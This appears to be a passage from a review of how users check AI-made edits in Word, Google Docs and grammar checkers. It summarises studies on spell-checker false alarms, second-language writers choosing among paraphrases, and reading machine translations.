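Microsoft made direct replacement the default in Word. Microsoft's *RM557673* (2026), a roadmap entry from February, announced that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, would edit documents directly from its ordinary chat. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* confirms that the chat pane opens with editing switched on, so a user who only wants advice has to select "Chat only". The roadmap entry calls all changes "fully reviewable and reversible", but how easy they are to review depends on whether Track Changes is on. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes if it is; otherwise, the user can undo them or look at earlier versions.

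Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Copilot can turn on tracking. The same help page says it can't, but *MC1384426* (Microsoft, 2026), a June notice to administrators, announced that users could turn on tracking from within Copilot on Windows and Mac, with worldwide release due to finish by early July. The help page is probably out of date on this point. *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of the feature, says changes are "visible by default", which is hard to reconcile with a setting that may be off. It is safest for users to switch on Track Changes themselves before asking for an edit, and to check that the first edit is marked.

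For shared documents, Copilot previews its changes in the chat and waits for approval, at least when it draws on the user's files, emails and other work data. Microsoft says this is to stop people from accidentally sharing something with colleagues. This precaution is sensible, but it does little for someone writing alone to a landlord or an employer, because her document isn't shared until she sends it.

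Anthropic's add-in for Word also leaves tracking to the user. *Use Claude for Word* explains that once she turns on a tracked changes mode, Word's own review pane shows the original text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion. Lawyers can expect this as standard, since they already exchange contracts with the changes marked. Microsoft's *MC1388706* (2026) lists tracked changes among the functions of its Copilot for Legal, which was in public preview in October.

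Google Docs comes closest to InkSync's approach. Its AI model, Gemini, places suggestions in the document, and Google's help page describes a button for accepting each one, along with "Accept all" and "Reject all". The edits stay private until the user approves them, as 9to5Google (2026) reported in March. In July, Google (2026) extended the same approach to feedback from colleagues. A user can, for example, ask Gemini to rewrite an introduction to address someone's comments, and then review the edits it suggests. For the "Refine" tool in its experimental version of Docs, however, Google lists only accepting or rejecting all the changes together.

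Software makers are still working on ways to help people find the changes an AI has made. Until the start of November 2026, people who asked Copilot to change an Excel workbook had to find the changes themselves. Microsoft (2026) then added links from the chat reply to each changed sheet, table or range.

### What a display can and cannot do

Tracked changes make it easy to reject one edit and keep the rest. Without them, a writer who dislikes one rewording in a page of improvements has to find the old sentence or give up all the improvements. Tracked changes also let her share the decision with a colleague who knows the language better, because the colleague can see exactly which words are in question. This may be their most valuable use for a second-language writer.

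Review displays don't show a reviewer whether a change is right. Word marks a corrected apostrophe and a reversed policy in the same way, and it can't identify which matters more. Laban and colleagues improved on this slightly by distinguishing edits that add facts from edits that don't, but a reviewer still had to check whether the facts were true.

A display of changes also cannot point to errors that the tool left uncorrected. In Karpo and Chernodub's test, the prompt for minimal edits left most of the errors in place, and among tracked changes those errors would look like text that someone had checked. A reviewer who jumps from one marked change to the next will never read most of them. In Word, she can hide the markup and read the text through once with every change shown as accepted before deciding on individual edits, but she may still not recognise the remaining errors.

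### The record after "accept all"

Tracked changes also record what the AI changed, and Hendrich recommends them to legal, finance and compliance staff who need "an audit trail". In Word, however, accepting or rejecting a change removes its markup, and that part of the record is lost. A single menu command can accept every change and stop tracking. Hiding the markup, by contrast, keeps the tracked changes in the file.

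After that command, the document contains the new words but no sign of which ones came from a machine. If an earlier version survives, comparing it with the final text will show what wording changed, but not who or what proposed each change or which suggestions the reviewer rejected. InkSync also cleared accepted edits from its editing view, but it made the later audit possible by keeping a copy of them and tracing them into the latest version of the document.

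The AI tool's own logs may not provide a record of the edits. Anthropic states that activity in Claude for Word does not appear in its audit logs for business customers, and that the add-in stores chats only in the user's browser, where the user can delete them at any time. An organisation that wants a lasting record should therefore save one copy with all the changes still marked and accept them in another. It should also check whose name appears on the edits. Word distinguishes changes by author, but neither Microsoft's help page on editing with Copilot nor Anthropic's specifies whether the assistant's edits appear under its own name or the user's.

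Even a complete record of edits may not show whether a person reviewed them, because accepting forty edits with one click can leave the same final text as considering them one by one. InkSync's labels suggest a partial remedy. If reviewers had to mark each edit as verified, incorrect or not sure, the organisation would at least know what they claimed to have checked. The "not sure" label would be especially useful when the reviewer has a limited command of the language, because a more qualified colleague could start with those edits.

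## Accepting or rejecting spelling and grammar corrections

Corrections should be the easiest edits to judge, but a checker can mark correct text as an error (a false alarm) or leave a real error unmarked (a missed error). It can also be right in two ways, by marking a real error or leaving correct text alone, and the four outcomes require different skills from the user.

| The text | The checker | What the user has to do |
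|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | Marks it | Recognise whether the suggested fix suits the sentence |
| Contains an error | Leaves it unmarked (missed error) | Notice it without a prompt, and produce the correct form herself |
| Is correct | Marks it (false alarm) | Know the text well enough to overrule the checker |
| Is correct | Leaves it unmarked | Nothing, as long as she doesn't change it |

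A spelling and grammar checker can mark correct words and miss real errors, so the user has to judge whether each marked word is actually wrong and whether the unmarked text contains errors.

A checker can also flag a real error but suggest the wrong correction. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022), in *Automated written corrective feedback*, ran 68 essays by new international students at a US university through the paid version of Grammarly and Word's built-in checker. Of the errors Grammarly flagged, 88% were real, but only 83% came with a suitable correction. One student wrote that "adolescent failed to recognize difference between video game and their real life". She evidently meant "adolescents", but Grammarly suggested "the adolescent". A learner who knows that something is missing before or after the noun could easily accept that suggestion.

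The two checkers missed far more errors than those figures suggest, particularly the kinds that learners often make.

| Type of error | Share marked by Grammarly | Share marked by Word |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 86% | 74% |
| Subject and verb don't agree | 67% | 35% |
| Articles ("a", "the") | 47% | Hardly covered |
| Prepositions | 33% | Hardly covered |

When Grammarly marked a preposition as wrong, it was right 94% of the time. A student who struggles with prepositions would see a few good corrections, but two-thirds of her preposition errors would stay unmarked.

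### How a checker affects strong and weak writers

Galletta and colleagues tested the three difficult outcomes in a 2005 experiment. They asked 65 students at a US university to edit a business letter in Word 2003, with the checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker marked, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it marked as wrong. The researchers divided the students by admissions test score into 33 stronger and 32 weaker writers.

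| Type of item | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker marked | Stronger writers did much better | Both groups improved, and the weaker writers caught up |
| Correct text the checker marked | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did far worse |
| Errors the checker missed | Stronger writers did much better | Stronger writers fell to the level of the weaker ones |

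Both stronger and weaker writers made correct text worse by following the checker's false alarms, though the researchers had expected these to fool mainly the weaker writers. With 65 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the stronger writers.

In one of the researchers' examples, the original sentence, "Multiple regression was run", is correct because multiple regression is the name of a single statistical method. Word underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions", presumably because "multiple" usually comes before a plural. Accepting this gives "Multiple regressions was run", which is ungrammatical. Word then underlined "was" and correctly suggested "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical and has no underlining, but it now describes several analyses instead of one.

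Someone who judged each mark by grammar alone would have had good reason to accept the second, and nothing would then have prompted her to reread the sentence. To reject the first mark, she had to know a term from statistics, and a high score on a verbal test doesn't guarantee that knowledge.

Stronger writers also did surprisingly badly on errors the checker missed, leaving about twice as many in the letter when it was on. Galletta and colleagues thought people had become lazy and stopped looking for errors because they expected the software to find them.

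Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, prefer another explanation. A strong writer who comes to "role-out" may hesitate, see no underlining, and conclude that the word is fine. A weaker writer would have missed the error anyway, so the checker does not hurt her performance. They point to research on breast cancer screening in which computer prompts made only the more skilled readers worse at finding the hardest cases.

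Each explanation has a different remedy. Lazy users need to put in more effort, while hesitant users need to know that the lack of an underline is poor evidence that a word is correct.

The experiment can't show whether a checker does more good than harm, because the researchers planted equal numbers of each type of item. In the essays Ranalli and Yamashita studied, Grammarly made about seven correct marks for every false alarm. At that ratio, a weak writer who accepts every correction will usually improve the text.

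### How sensitive the checker should be

A checker can estimate how likely a word is to be wrong and mark it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Gadala and colleagues tested whether the best threshold depends on the user.

In one study, 47 people, mostly students, edited four passages of about 650 words each, two easy and two difficult. A simulated spell-checker highlighted words in red without suggesting corrections, and participants knew it made mistakes. Each person used a sensitive setting for one easy and one difficult passage, and a more cautious setting for the other two. The checker made the same total number of mistakes in a passage at both settings, but the type of mistake differed.

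| | Easy passage, sensitive | Easy passage, cautious | Difficult passage, sensitive | Difficult passage, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings marked | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| False alarms | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Errors left after editing (average) | 6.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

On average, it made little difference whether the setting was sensitive or cautious. But on the easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the cautious one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

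A plausible explanation is that good editors could dismiss false alarms on easy words and benefit from the extra marks, while the false alarms misled weaker editors. On difficult words, weaker editors may have needed as many marks as possible. The statistical support is mixed. The full pattern, combining ability, difficulty and setting, was reliable in three of the four analyses, but the simpler result for easy passages held for only one of the two measures of ability.

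The other measure of ability, a 30-word dictation, produced a result much like Galletta's. People who did well in the dictation left an average of 23 of the four passages' 60 misspellings uncorrected, compared with 36 for those who did badly. But the two groups turned almost the same number of correct words into misspellings (7.3 and 7.6).

Users may not choose the setting that works best for them. At the end, 35 participants said which of the two checkers they preferred, and they were not reliably more likely to pick the one that had worked better for them. Good spellers chose no better than poor ones, and people for whom the difference between the checkers was large chose no better than the others. A company that offers a sensitivity control would do better to test which setting suits which users than to rely on their preferences.

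The checker offered no corrections, so participants had to supply the right spelling themselves. This helps explain why so many errors remained at the sensitive setting, even though the checker highlighted every misspelling. For example, a participant might change "ellicit" to "elicit" when the sentence needed "illicit". Most real tools suggest a word, which makes errors easier to fix but means users can accept a wrong suggestion.

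### Checkers and awareness of one's own errors

Regular use of a checker might also affect how well people spell without one. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. They recruited 100 native English speakers online and analysed results from 88. Participants listened to 50 sentences and typed the missing word in each without a spell-checker. The software then underlined their misspellings in red, and they could click on a word to see the correct spelling. About five minutes later, they retook the test, again without a spell-checker.

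The researchers measured awareness as the share of each participant's original errors that she looked up and then spelled correctly in the second test. They divided participants at the median and compared people who said they used a spell-checker in daily life with those who said they didn't.

| Average errors in the second test | Spell-checker users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Higher awareness | 1.7 | 1.0 |
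| Lower awareness | 7.7 | 3.0 |

The table appears to show that spell-checkers harm people who are less aware of their errors and hardly affect the rest. The difference between the groups was right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = .050). If awareness didn't change the effect of using a checker, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty.

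The design is a bigger problem than the p-value. The awareness score counts errors that people fixed in the second test, so the higher-awareness group was almost bound to have few errors left. That leaves little room for checker use to make a difference in that group. People also chose whether to use a checker, and poor spellers have more reason to. Wei and Nishimoto acknowledge this possibility and caution against strong causal claims. They adjusted for first-test scores in a separate analysis, but not in the comparison of the four groups.

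The record of clicks is more useful for anyone designing a review tool. The higher-awareness group looked up 98% of their marked errors and the lower-awareness group only 19%, although seeing the answer took just one click. Asking people whether they notice their mistakes could not replace observing what they did, because their answers barely helped predict their second score.

### What second-language writers accept

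Second-language writers make more errors for a checker to find, and they often have less of the knowledge needed to overrule it. For *Native and non-native speakers' reaction to Grammarly-flagged errors* (2022), El Ebyary recorded the screens of three British and three Chinese students at a UK university while they wrote short essays with Grammarly. The British students accepted 54 of the 62 suggestions they received. The Chinese students accepted all 40 of theirs, although their English was good enough to score 7 out of 9 overall on IELTS, a common admissions test.

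Six people are too few to establish a difference between native and second-language writers. El Ebyary also didn't count how many of the suggestions were wrong, so accepting all 40 may have been mostly right. If Grammarly's false alarm rate was the same as in Ranalli and Yamashita's essays, about five of the 40 suggestions would have been wrong.

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) found that non-native writers accepted more suggested phrases than native writers did. The study did not establish whether non-native writers found the suggestions more helpful or had more trouble spotting their faults.

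To separate the two, researchers have to know which suggestions are bad. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text. The software put a spelling or grammar error into two of every five suggestions. Just under half of the participants were not native English speakers, but all of them used English daily for work or study.

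If people had picked suggestions at random, about 40% of those they accepted would have contained a planted error. The averages were 14.6% in one group and 22.6% in the other, so participants avoided many of the faulty suggestions. Everyone noticed that the assistant made language errors, but they still accepted some of them. Some participants said they had fixed errors after accepting a suggestion, so fewer errors would have reached the final letter.

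Native language made no statistically reliable difference, but a study of this size could easily miss one. The participants were also fairly confident writers, and Rismani and colleagues chose errors that were clear and easy to fix, so the result may not apply to a B1 writer judging a doubtful use of "a" or "the". Errors were also easier to avoid than in a grammar checker, because participants could pick another suggestion.

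One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other watched a longer video that also explained how it worked. The researchers expected the explanation to make people more careful, but the group that saw it accepted more faulty suggestions and wrote letters with more errors. Understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. However, an earlier pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, and the group with the longer video included more second-language writers. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in accepted errors was no longer statistically reliable.

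Some older evidence suggests that learners choose well. In *User Input and Interactions on Microsoft Research ESL Assistant*, Leacock, Gamon and Brockett studied the logs of a writing tool for English learners that went online in 2008. They judged the quality of its suggestions and compared their judgments with what users did. They concluded that repeat users "typically make informed choices". These users may have been better at using the tool than those who tried it once, so the finding is weaker evidence about learners in general.

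A learner's draft may cause a chatbot to make a wrong correction. *When Scaffolding Breaks*, a 2025 study, describes this problem in school English classes. It examined 632 sentences that pupils wrote with the help of a language model. In the low-performing group, 86.2% of these sentences were grammatical, so about one in seven still contained an error. When pupils asked the model to correct English sentences built on Korean grammar, it sometimes misinterpreted the sentence and returned one with a different meaning. The new sentence would still count as grammatical if it was well formed, even though the correction had failed.

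### Knowing the subject, and reading without help first

Knowing a particular kind of writing may protect people from bad corrections where general language skill doesn't. Gardner and Faust (2024) review *Automated written corrective feedback in research paper revision*, a book by Guo, Feng and Hua about 40 Chinese doctoral students who already had good English. Grammarly did worse on their research papers than on the placement essays. Only 67% of its marks on the papers were correct, and it caught about a third of the errors.

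Students who had published before, or who knew what readers expect of a research paper, were less likely to accept Grammarly's suggestions uncritically. They became suspicious when a suggestion went against the conventions of their field. A student with this kind of knowledge would have kept "Multiple regression was run". The evidence is thin, however, because Guo and colleagues interviewed only four volunteers for this part of the research.

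Guo and colleagues had one group of students revise their papers with Grammarly from the start, while another group revised without it first and used it in a later round. The second group corrected significantly more of their errors. The first group had been told that Grammarly couldn't catch everything, but the researchers suspect that these students still relied on it too much and overlooked errors it didn't mark.

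This fits well with Galletta's result for missed errors. With the checker off, writers can't take a missing underline as a sign that a sentence is correct, so they have to judge each sentence themselves. Reading the text through before running the checker has no drawback except the time it takes, and it seems to be the best-supported advice for writers skilled enough to find some of their own errors, though beginners have less to gain from it.

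Ranalli and Yamashita give another reason to leave the checker until later. They timed 20 second-language students writing with Grammarly on. Marks on earlier text appeared an average of 17 seconds after the student had finished the marked words, while a typical burst of writing lasted about 12 seconds. Students had therefore usually started another phrase and had to interrupt it to consider the mark. The researchers didn't test whether this led to worse decisions, but they suggest that checking at a suitable break would give students more room to think about each suggestion.

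### From older checkers to language models

The checker in Galletta's experiment was crude by current standards. In a test that Galletta and colleagues cite, Word 2003 found only six of the 20 most common grammar errors and suggested the wrong correction for two of them. Language models can correct a much wider range of errors, so the harm from missed errors should shrink, even if users become less watchful.

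Suppose a text contains 20 errors. An older checker marks ten, and a wary user finds four of the others, which leaves six. A newer tool marks 18, and the user trusts it so much that she misses the other two. The text ends up with fewer errors even though she reviewed it less well. Gardner and Faust worry that people will rely on these tools more as the tools improve, and they are probably right. That reliance may be a good trade for someone who only wants to send a correct letter, but it is a worse one for a learner who wants to write without help, or when one of the two remaining errors changes a price or a date.

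Flawed corrections give less reason for optimism. Some false alarms in older checkers introduced obvious errors that a user could have caught by rereading the sentence. A language model usually returns a fluent sentence even when it has changed the meaning, as in the grammar edit that reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars. If strong writers followed bad advice from Word 2003, they are unlikely to be better at resisting bad advice that reads well. They may see it less often, but that also gives them less practice in rejecting it.

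Language models also reword text that was already correct, as they did in the learner essays. The four outcomes don't cover these changes well, because both versions may be correct. The user has to judge a rewording even though she asked only for a grammar check.

None of these studies hid subtle changes of meaning among good grammar corrections and counted how many of those changes second-language writers accepted. Such a study would be the closest modern equivalent of Galletta's experiment. Rismani and colleagues counted accepted errors, but they deliberately used errors that were easy to recognise.

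The question of sensitivity also applies to LLM-based grammar correction. The repeated-runs method in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* keeps an edit only if enough runs agree on it. A high threshold removes unnecessary changes, and the paper suggests that a lower one might recover some missed errors. Gadala's results are a reason to test the threshold with users as well as on a benchmark, since the threshold that produces the most accurate list of edits may not leave the fewest errors after a particular person has reviewed it.

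## Choosing between rewordings in a second language

A writer who asks for a rewording gets several grammatical sentences and no rule for picking the best one. *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean student who had written "I figured out that there was a mistake" and asked an AI tool for alternatives. One suggestion was "I discovered that an error had been made". Another began with "I concluded" and called the mistake a "miscalculation".

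These sentences differ in meaning. "Miscalculation" is narrower than "mistake", so it suits a grade that someone added up wrongly but not a page that went missing. "Concluded" suggests that the student worked out that there was an error, while "discovered" only means that the student found it. The sentences also differ in tone. "An error had been made" leaves out who made it, which is tactful if the reader did the marking. "I figured out that there was a mistake" is grammatical but unusual, since most English speakers would say they had noticed or found one.

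The student combined the two suggestions into "I discovered that there was a miscalculation". This is a good sentence if the problem was arithmetic, which only the student could know.

### Five aids for comparing paraphrases

The research began with interviews in which 15 second-language writers, including the man who worried about "apply for leave," wrote an email with their usual tools and talked through their decisions. Kim, Kim and colleagues reported that eight looked for example sentences in sources they trusted, such as dictionaries. Four valued written explanations, and three relied on figures such as the number of search results. For important texts, three turned to native-speaking friends or proofreading services. One said such friends usually reply, "It is not wrong, but we usually say it like this." Seven had given up on getting a result they were happy with.

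Kim and colleagues then built ParaScope, a writing tool that offers four paraphrases of any text the user selects. The paraphrases came from a version of GPT-3, which is several generations behind current models. Next to the paraphrases, the tool showed buttons for five aids modelled on what the interviewees and existing tools used. After trying the tool, participants rated each aid from 1 to 5.

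| Aid | What it shows | Used in | Trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Each paraphrase in Korean | 63% of choices | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Score | A percentage for each paraphrase | 48% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Explanation | An AI-written note on tone and suitable uses | 41% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Frequency | How often a phrase occurs in a large collection of American English | 9% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Example sentences | Uses of a phrase in newspapers, magazines and academic journals | 7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |

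The participants were 22 Korean university students. By their own estimate, five had A2 English, ten B1 and seven B2. After a tutorial, each had about 20 minutes to write an email, for example to ask a professor to correct a grade.

They asked for paraphrases 258 times and accepted a suggestion 62% of the time. They opened at least one aid in 193 of those cases and accepted a suggestion in 67% of them, compared with 45% when they used no aid. This doesn't show that the aids made people more willing to accept, because people had more reason to open an aid when one of the four paraphrases tempted them than when they could see at once that none would do.

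People used example sentences least, even though they trusted them most. The sentences come from human writers, but a student had to decide which phrase to look up, type it in, read the results and work out whether they applied to her email. One participant complained that she couldn't get a clear answer from them. Getting a number or a sentence in Korean took one click and hardly any thought.

### Screening first, then a closer look

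Fifteen of the 22 participants described using the aids to narrow the options quickly and roughly to a few candidates, which they then considered properly. Participants mostly used the score, translation and explanation in the first seconds, and the share of clicks on examples and frequency grew the longer a choice took. Five students checked example sentences when an explanation left them unsure. Four used frequency to break ties, and six used the score. One of the six reasoned that if she couldn't decide between two sentences, the one with the higher score was perhaps better.

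Screening saves effort, but it can eliminate the best suggestion before the writer has considered it properly. For example, a tactful sentence may be dropped because of a low score.

Weaker writers leaned on the aids more heavily.

| | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in which they used an aid | 92% | 81% | 48% |
| Aids used per choice | 2.4 | 1.96 | 1.17 |
| Choices in which they used the score | 72% | 51% | 19% |

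The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a B2 student can often rule out a paraphrase by reading it, while an A2 student may need help to understand it. The heavy use of the score is more worrying. One A2 student relied on it because "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do". That was probably true, but the score measured something much narrower than good English. A B2 student who couldn't tell what the score was based on trusted her own judgement instead.

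Adding more aids had mixed effects. The same A2 student said she had deferred to the score when it was the only aid, and felt more in control once she could compare it with the others. But five participants found the amount of information stressful, and one felt obliged to check every aid even for easy sentences. Kim and colleagues suggest showing the simple aids first and the detailed ones on request, and linking the aids so that clicking on a doubtful phrase would bring up examples of it. Linking seems the more valuable change, because it would remove the typing that discouraged people from using the evidence they trusted most.

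### Whether the writers chose well

Kim and colleagues asked 24 native English speakers to compare 112 of the chosen paraphrases with the sentences they replaced. For each pair, three people judged which sentence sounded more natural and three judged which was more polite. The paraphrase won 65% of the comparisons for naturalness and 67% of those for politeness. An automatic checker also found fewer errors in the paraphrases, an average of 0.13 per sentence compared with 0.42 in the originals.

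Paraphrasing usually helped, but about a third of the judgements favoured the student's original wording. Current models would probably write more natural paraphrases. That could make the choice harder in another way, since a writer comparing four equally natural sentences can choose only by meaning and tone.

The ratings are weak evidence of how well the students chose. The judges compared each chosen paraphrase with the original but never saw the three that the student had rejected. If all four were better than the original, picking one at random would have produced the same improvement. The judges also didn't assess whether the paraphrase kept the student's meaning, so one that changed her request could still have been rated more polite and more natural. The study also could not show that the aids improved the choices, because only 12 of the 112 paraphrases were chosen without them.

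In a better test, qualified reviewers who knew what the writer wanted to say and to whom would rank all four suggestions. Researchers would then check how often writers picked the best one or avoided a bad one.

Without such a test, people's confidence doesn't show that they chose well. Thirteen of the 22 participants said that having several aids made them more confident, and the full set scored 4.5 out of 5 for confidence, higher than any single aid. But the aids can agree and all be wrong. A paraphrase might have a high score, a smooth Korean translation and an explanation calling it formal, and still contain the wrong request to the professor. In the housing conversations that Xiao and colleagues studied, immigrants who could edit their messages felt more in control, but their partners noticed no reliable difference in the immigrants' control, and the two sides reached less agreement.

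### Rules of thumb and where they fail

Second-language writers often have to judge rewordings by indirect signs of quality. Three of the rules they use are reasonable, but each fails predictably.

One interviewee checked whether each suggestion sounded natural in English by pasting it into Papago, a Korean translation service, and treating odd Korean as a sign of odd English. This is a poor test of naturalness because the Korean wording comes from the translation system. A translation can still help a writer understand a suggestion, and it may reveal that the meaning has changed.

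Translation can make good English look strange and can hide mistakes. "I hope this email finds you well" is a stock opening in English, but it sounds odd translated word for word into Korean, because it describes the email as looking for the reader. Another interviewee had written "The ratio of participants who are X is high", which angered their academic advisor because English calls for "proportion" here. The interviewee explained that both words have the same Korean translation, so checking the sentence in Korean would not have revealed the mistake.

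Tone is even harder to check this way. Korean verb endings show how respectful the speaker is being, so the system has to pick a level of politeness even when the English has few clues about which to use. It could translate a blunt "Send me the corrected grade" into a courteous Korean sentence.

In the ParaScope study, using the score or the explanation was associated with accepting a suggestion, but using the translation was not. Kim and colleagues think that translations helped people more with understanding the suggestions than with comparing them. Translations may also have sometimes helped by showing that a suggestion changed the meaning, which would lead people to reject it. Acceptance rates therefore can't show which aid is most useful.

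One interviewee searched for expressions on Google and took a large number of results as a sign that native speakers used them. Checking frequency can catch an error that translation misses. It could have helped with the "ratio" sentence, for example, because "the proportion of participants" is probably more common in academic writing.

However, a count of how often people use a phrase doesn't show whether it suits a particular situation. "As soon as possible" is extremely common, but "Please correct my grade as soon as possible" sounds pushy in an email to a professor. Counting also favours general words over precise ones. "Mistake" is more common than "miscalculation", even when "miscalculation" would make it clearer what to fix.

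Kim, Kim and colleagues warn that ranking methods and advertising can affect search engine results. One of their interviewees said he would look for videos explaining "I wish you are doing well". That search may return plenty of material about the usual phrase, "I hope you are doing well". A fixed collection of texts is more reliable, but ParaScope's ended in 2019 and its counts covered phrases of at most four words. Its example sentences came from edited publications, which are not the best guide to writing an email.

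A higher ParaScope score doesn't necessarily mean a better sentence, because the score rewarded a paraphrase for using different words and sentence structure as well as for keeping the original meaning. That makes sense for measuring how well a program paraphrases, but a writer who only wants a good sentence has no reason to prefer the one that changes most.

Suppose a student has written "Could you please look at my grade again?" and gets two suggestions: "Could you please check my grade again?" and "I need you to reconsider my mark." The second could earn more points for its new wording, but it turns a request into a demand, and the score has no separate measure of politeness to penalize that.

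The method scored a paraphrase by comparing it with its source, so it also couldn't score the original sentence. The tool therefore couldn't show when the student's own version was the best of the five. Eleven participants wanted to see their original alongside the suggestions, with the same aids. Designers could easily add this, and writers can keep their own draft in view and treat it as one of the options.

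Some other tools display a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its suggestion is to be right. One interviewee paid close attention to suggestions near 100% and treated those near 50% as options to consider. That is sensible only if the estimates are accurate, and Kim, Kim and colleagues point out that models can be overconfident. Even an accurate estimate doesn't account for information the model lacks, such as how well the writer knows her professor.

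ParaScope's explanations had the same weakness. The model that wrote them received only the original text and the paraphrase, so it described a sentence as suitable for instructors without any information about who would read it. A person using a chatbot can now supply this information. They can at least ask "Will my professor think I am accusing her of a mistake?" rather than "Which of these is more polite?", which invites a general answer.

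### Other tools and other people

In *Use of an AI-Powered Rewriting Support Software in Context with Other Tools*, Ito and colleagues observed and interviewed second-language writers as they polished academic essays with Langsmith, an AI rewriting tool. Most combined it with other software, such as machine translation. Those who used machine translation understood and evaluated Langsmith's suggestions differently from those who didn't. Given the same suggestions, one writer may therefore be judging the English itself and another a translation of it. A company that tests its rewriting tool without other software could miss this difference.

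Extra tools didn't necessarily help writers decide. *(Dis)placed Contributions* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the writers in Ito's study spent a long time examining suggestions and were still unsure whether to accept them.

Xiao, Chen and their co-authors found similar doubts when they paired 32 Japanese speakers with limited working English with 32 native English speakers. The two partners in each pair took turns writing an article for an advice column. All the Japanese writers used machine translation, and some also used paraphrasing tools. One of them, who wanted to express sympathy with a reader, put her clumsy English sentences into a paraphraser called Ginger. She studied its suggestions for a long time but couldn't tell how they differed, so she kept her own version and hoped her co-writer would fix any mistakes. Another spent about five minutes looking for an English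 version of "I have come to like myself" and still wasn't sure of the result.

Keeping a clumsy sentence is reasonable for someone with a fluent co-writer. The native speakers reworded 47% of the passages they could have edited, compared with 7% for the Japanese writers.

But the native speakers were reluctant to change the tone. Two of the Japanese writers had drafted gentle advice in Japanese, run it through Google Translate, and expected their partners to revise the English. One translation read, "why don't you stop comparing yourself to others and focus on yourself?" The writer's partner thought it sounded accusatory but left it alone because he or she didn't want to seem to judge the writer's intentions. The other native speaker also noticed a sentence that seemed to blame the reader, but kept it to avoid taking over the piece.

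Most of the native speakers didn't realise how much their partners had used translation and paraphrasing tools. Many assumed from the fluent English that their partners wrote the language well and had chosen the tone deliberately, so they didn't see the need for help that a clumsy draft would have shown. The writer could have prevented this with a short note saying that the passage was machine-translated and was meant to sound gentle. Her partner would then have had permission to change the tone and could have checked the English against what she meant.

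### Simpler wording and explanations of use

Some second-language writers may deal with the difficulty by choosing words they already know. *Bridging or broadening Gaps?*, a study from the University of California, Riverside, asked 327 native and non-native English writers in the United States to write a job application letter. Each received AI-generated text with either simple or advanced vocabulary and could use as much of it as they liked. Non-native writers favoured the simpler text, while native writers tended to take more from the advanced text. The difference was larger among people with little confidence in their writing.

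The study's data didn't support an obvious explanation, that each group used the text it considered better than its own. A writer may think an advanced phrase is excellent and still avoid it because she couldn't defend it in an interview, or because it doesn't sound like her. The study measured how much AI text people used, so it doesn't show whether the simpler choices made better letters. But simple wording is easier to review, so a student who asks for a paraphrase in plain, common words is more likely to notice if its meaning has changed.

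Writers can't always avoid unfamiliar words, and they may want to learn them. An explanation of how people use an expression may help them do this more than a finished sentence would. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) tested this with new English expressions. Non-native speakers wrote with different kinds of help or none, and native speakers rated how well the writing suited the context. The average rating was 6.44 without help and 7.43 with an AI explanation, while native writers scored 7.67. A conventional dictionary also helped, at 7.28. An AI rewrite averaged 7.06 and an AI definition 6.93, but neither was reliably better than no help.

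The gap between the explanation and the rewrite is small enough to be due to chance, so the result doesn't prove that explaining works better. New slang is also an unusually hard case, and the people rated here were writing with an expression rather than choosing among four paraphrases. But the scores come from the kind of reader the writer is trying to reach, rather than from her own confidence. They also suggest that a dictionary is still a good way to check a phrase suggested by an AI tool.

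## Checking a translation when you know only one of the languages

The writers who pasted English suggestions into a Korean translator could also read the English. Many users of translation tools can read only one of the two texts, and what they can check depends on which one it is.

Suppose a tenant receives a letter from her landlord in a language she can't read and has a tool translate it. She can tell whether the translation makes sense, but not whether it matches the letter. Researchers call this inbound translation. If she replies in her own language and has the tool translate her reply, which is outbound translation, she knows what she meant but can't read what the landlord will see. Outbound translation puts more responsibility on her, because the landlord may not know she used a machine and will take any mistake as her own words.

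### Reading a message in translation

The "bristle instrument" comes from a study of inbound translation. Xiao and colleagues asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. In each of four trials, visitors saw a Spanish message about where she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They also chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish and rated their confidence, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

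The translations in the first and last trials were correct, and the two in between contained errors. Each visitor saw only one of three kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Translation shown | Effect on the choice of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency error | "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" ("aol" should be "tree") | None, because only one picture showed white speakers |
| Harmless error of meaning | "There were several girls in glasses" (should be "several small screens") | None, because the right picture showed women in glasses on screens |
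| Misleading error of meaning | "There were several girls in glasses" (same Spanish phrase) | The wrong picture showed a girl in glasses |

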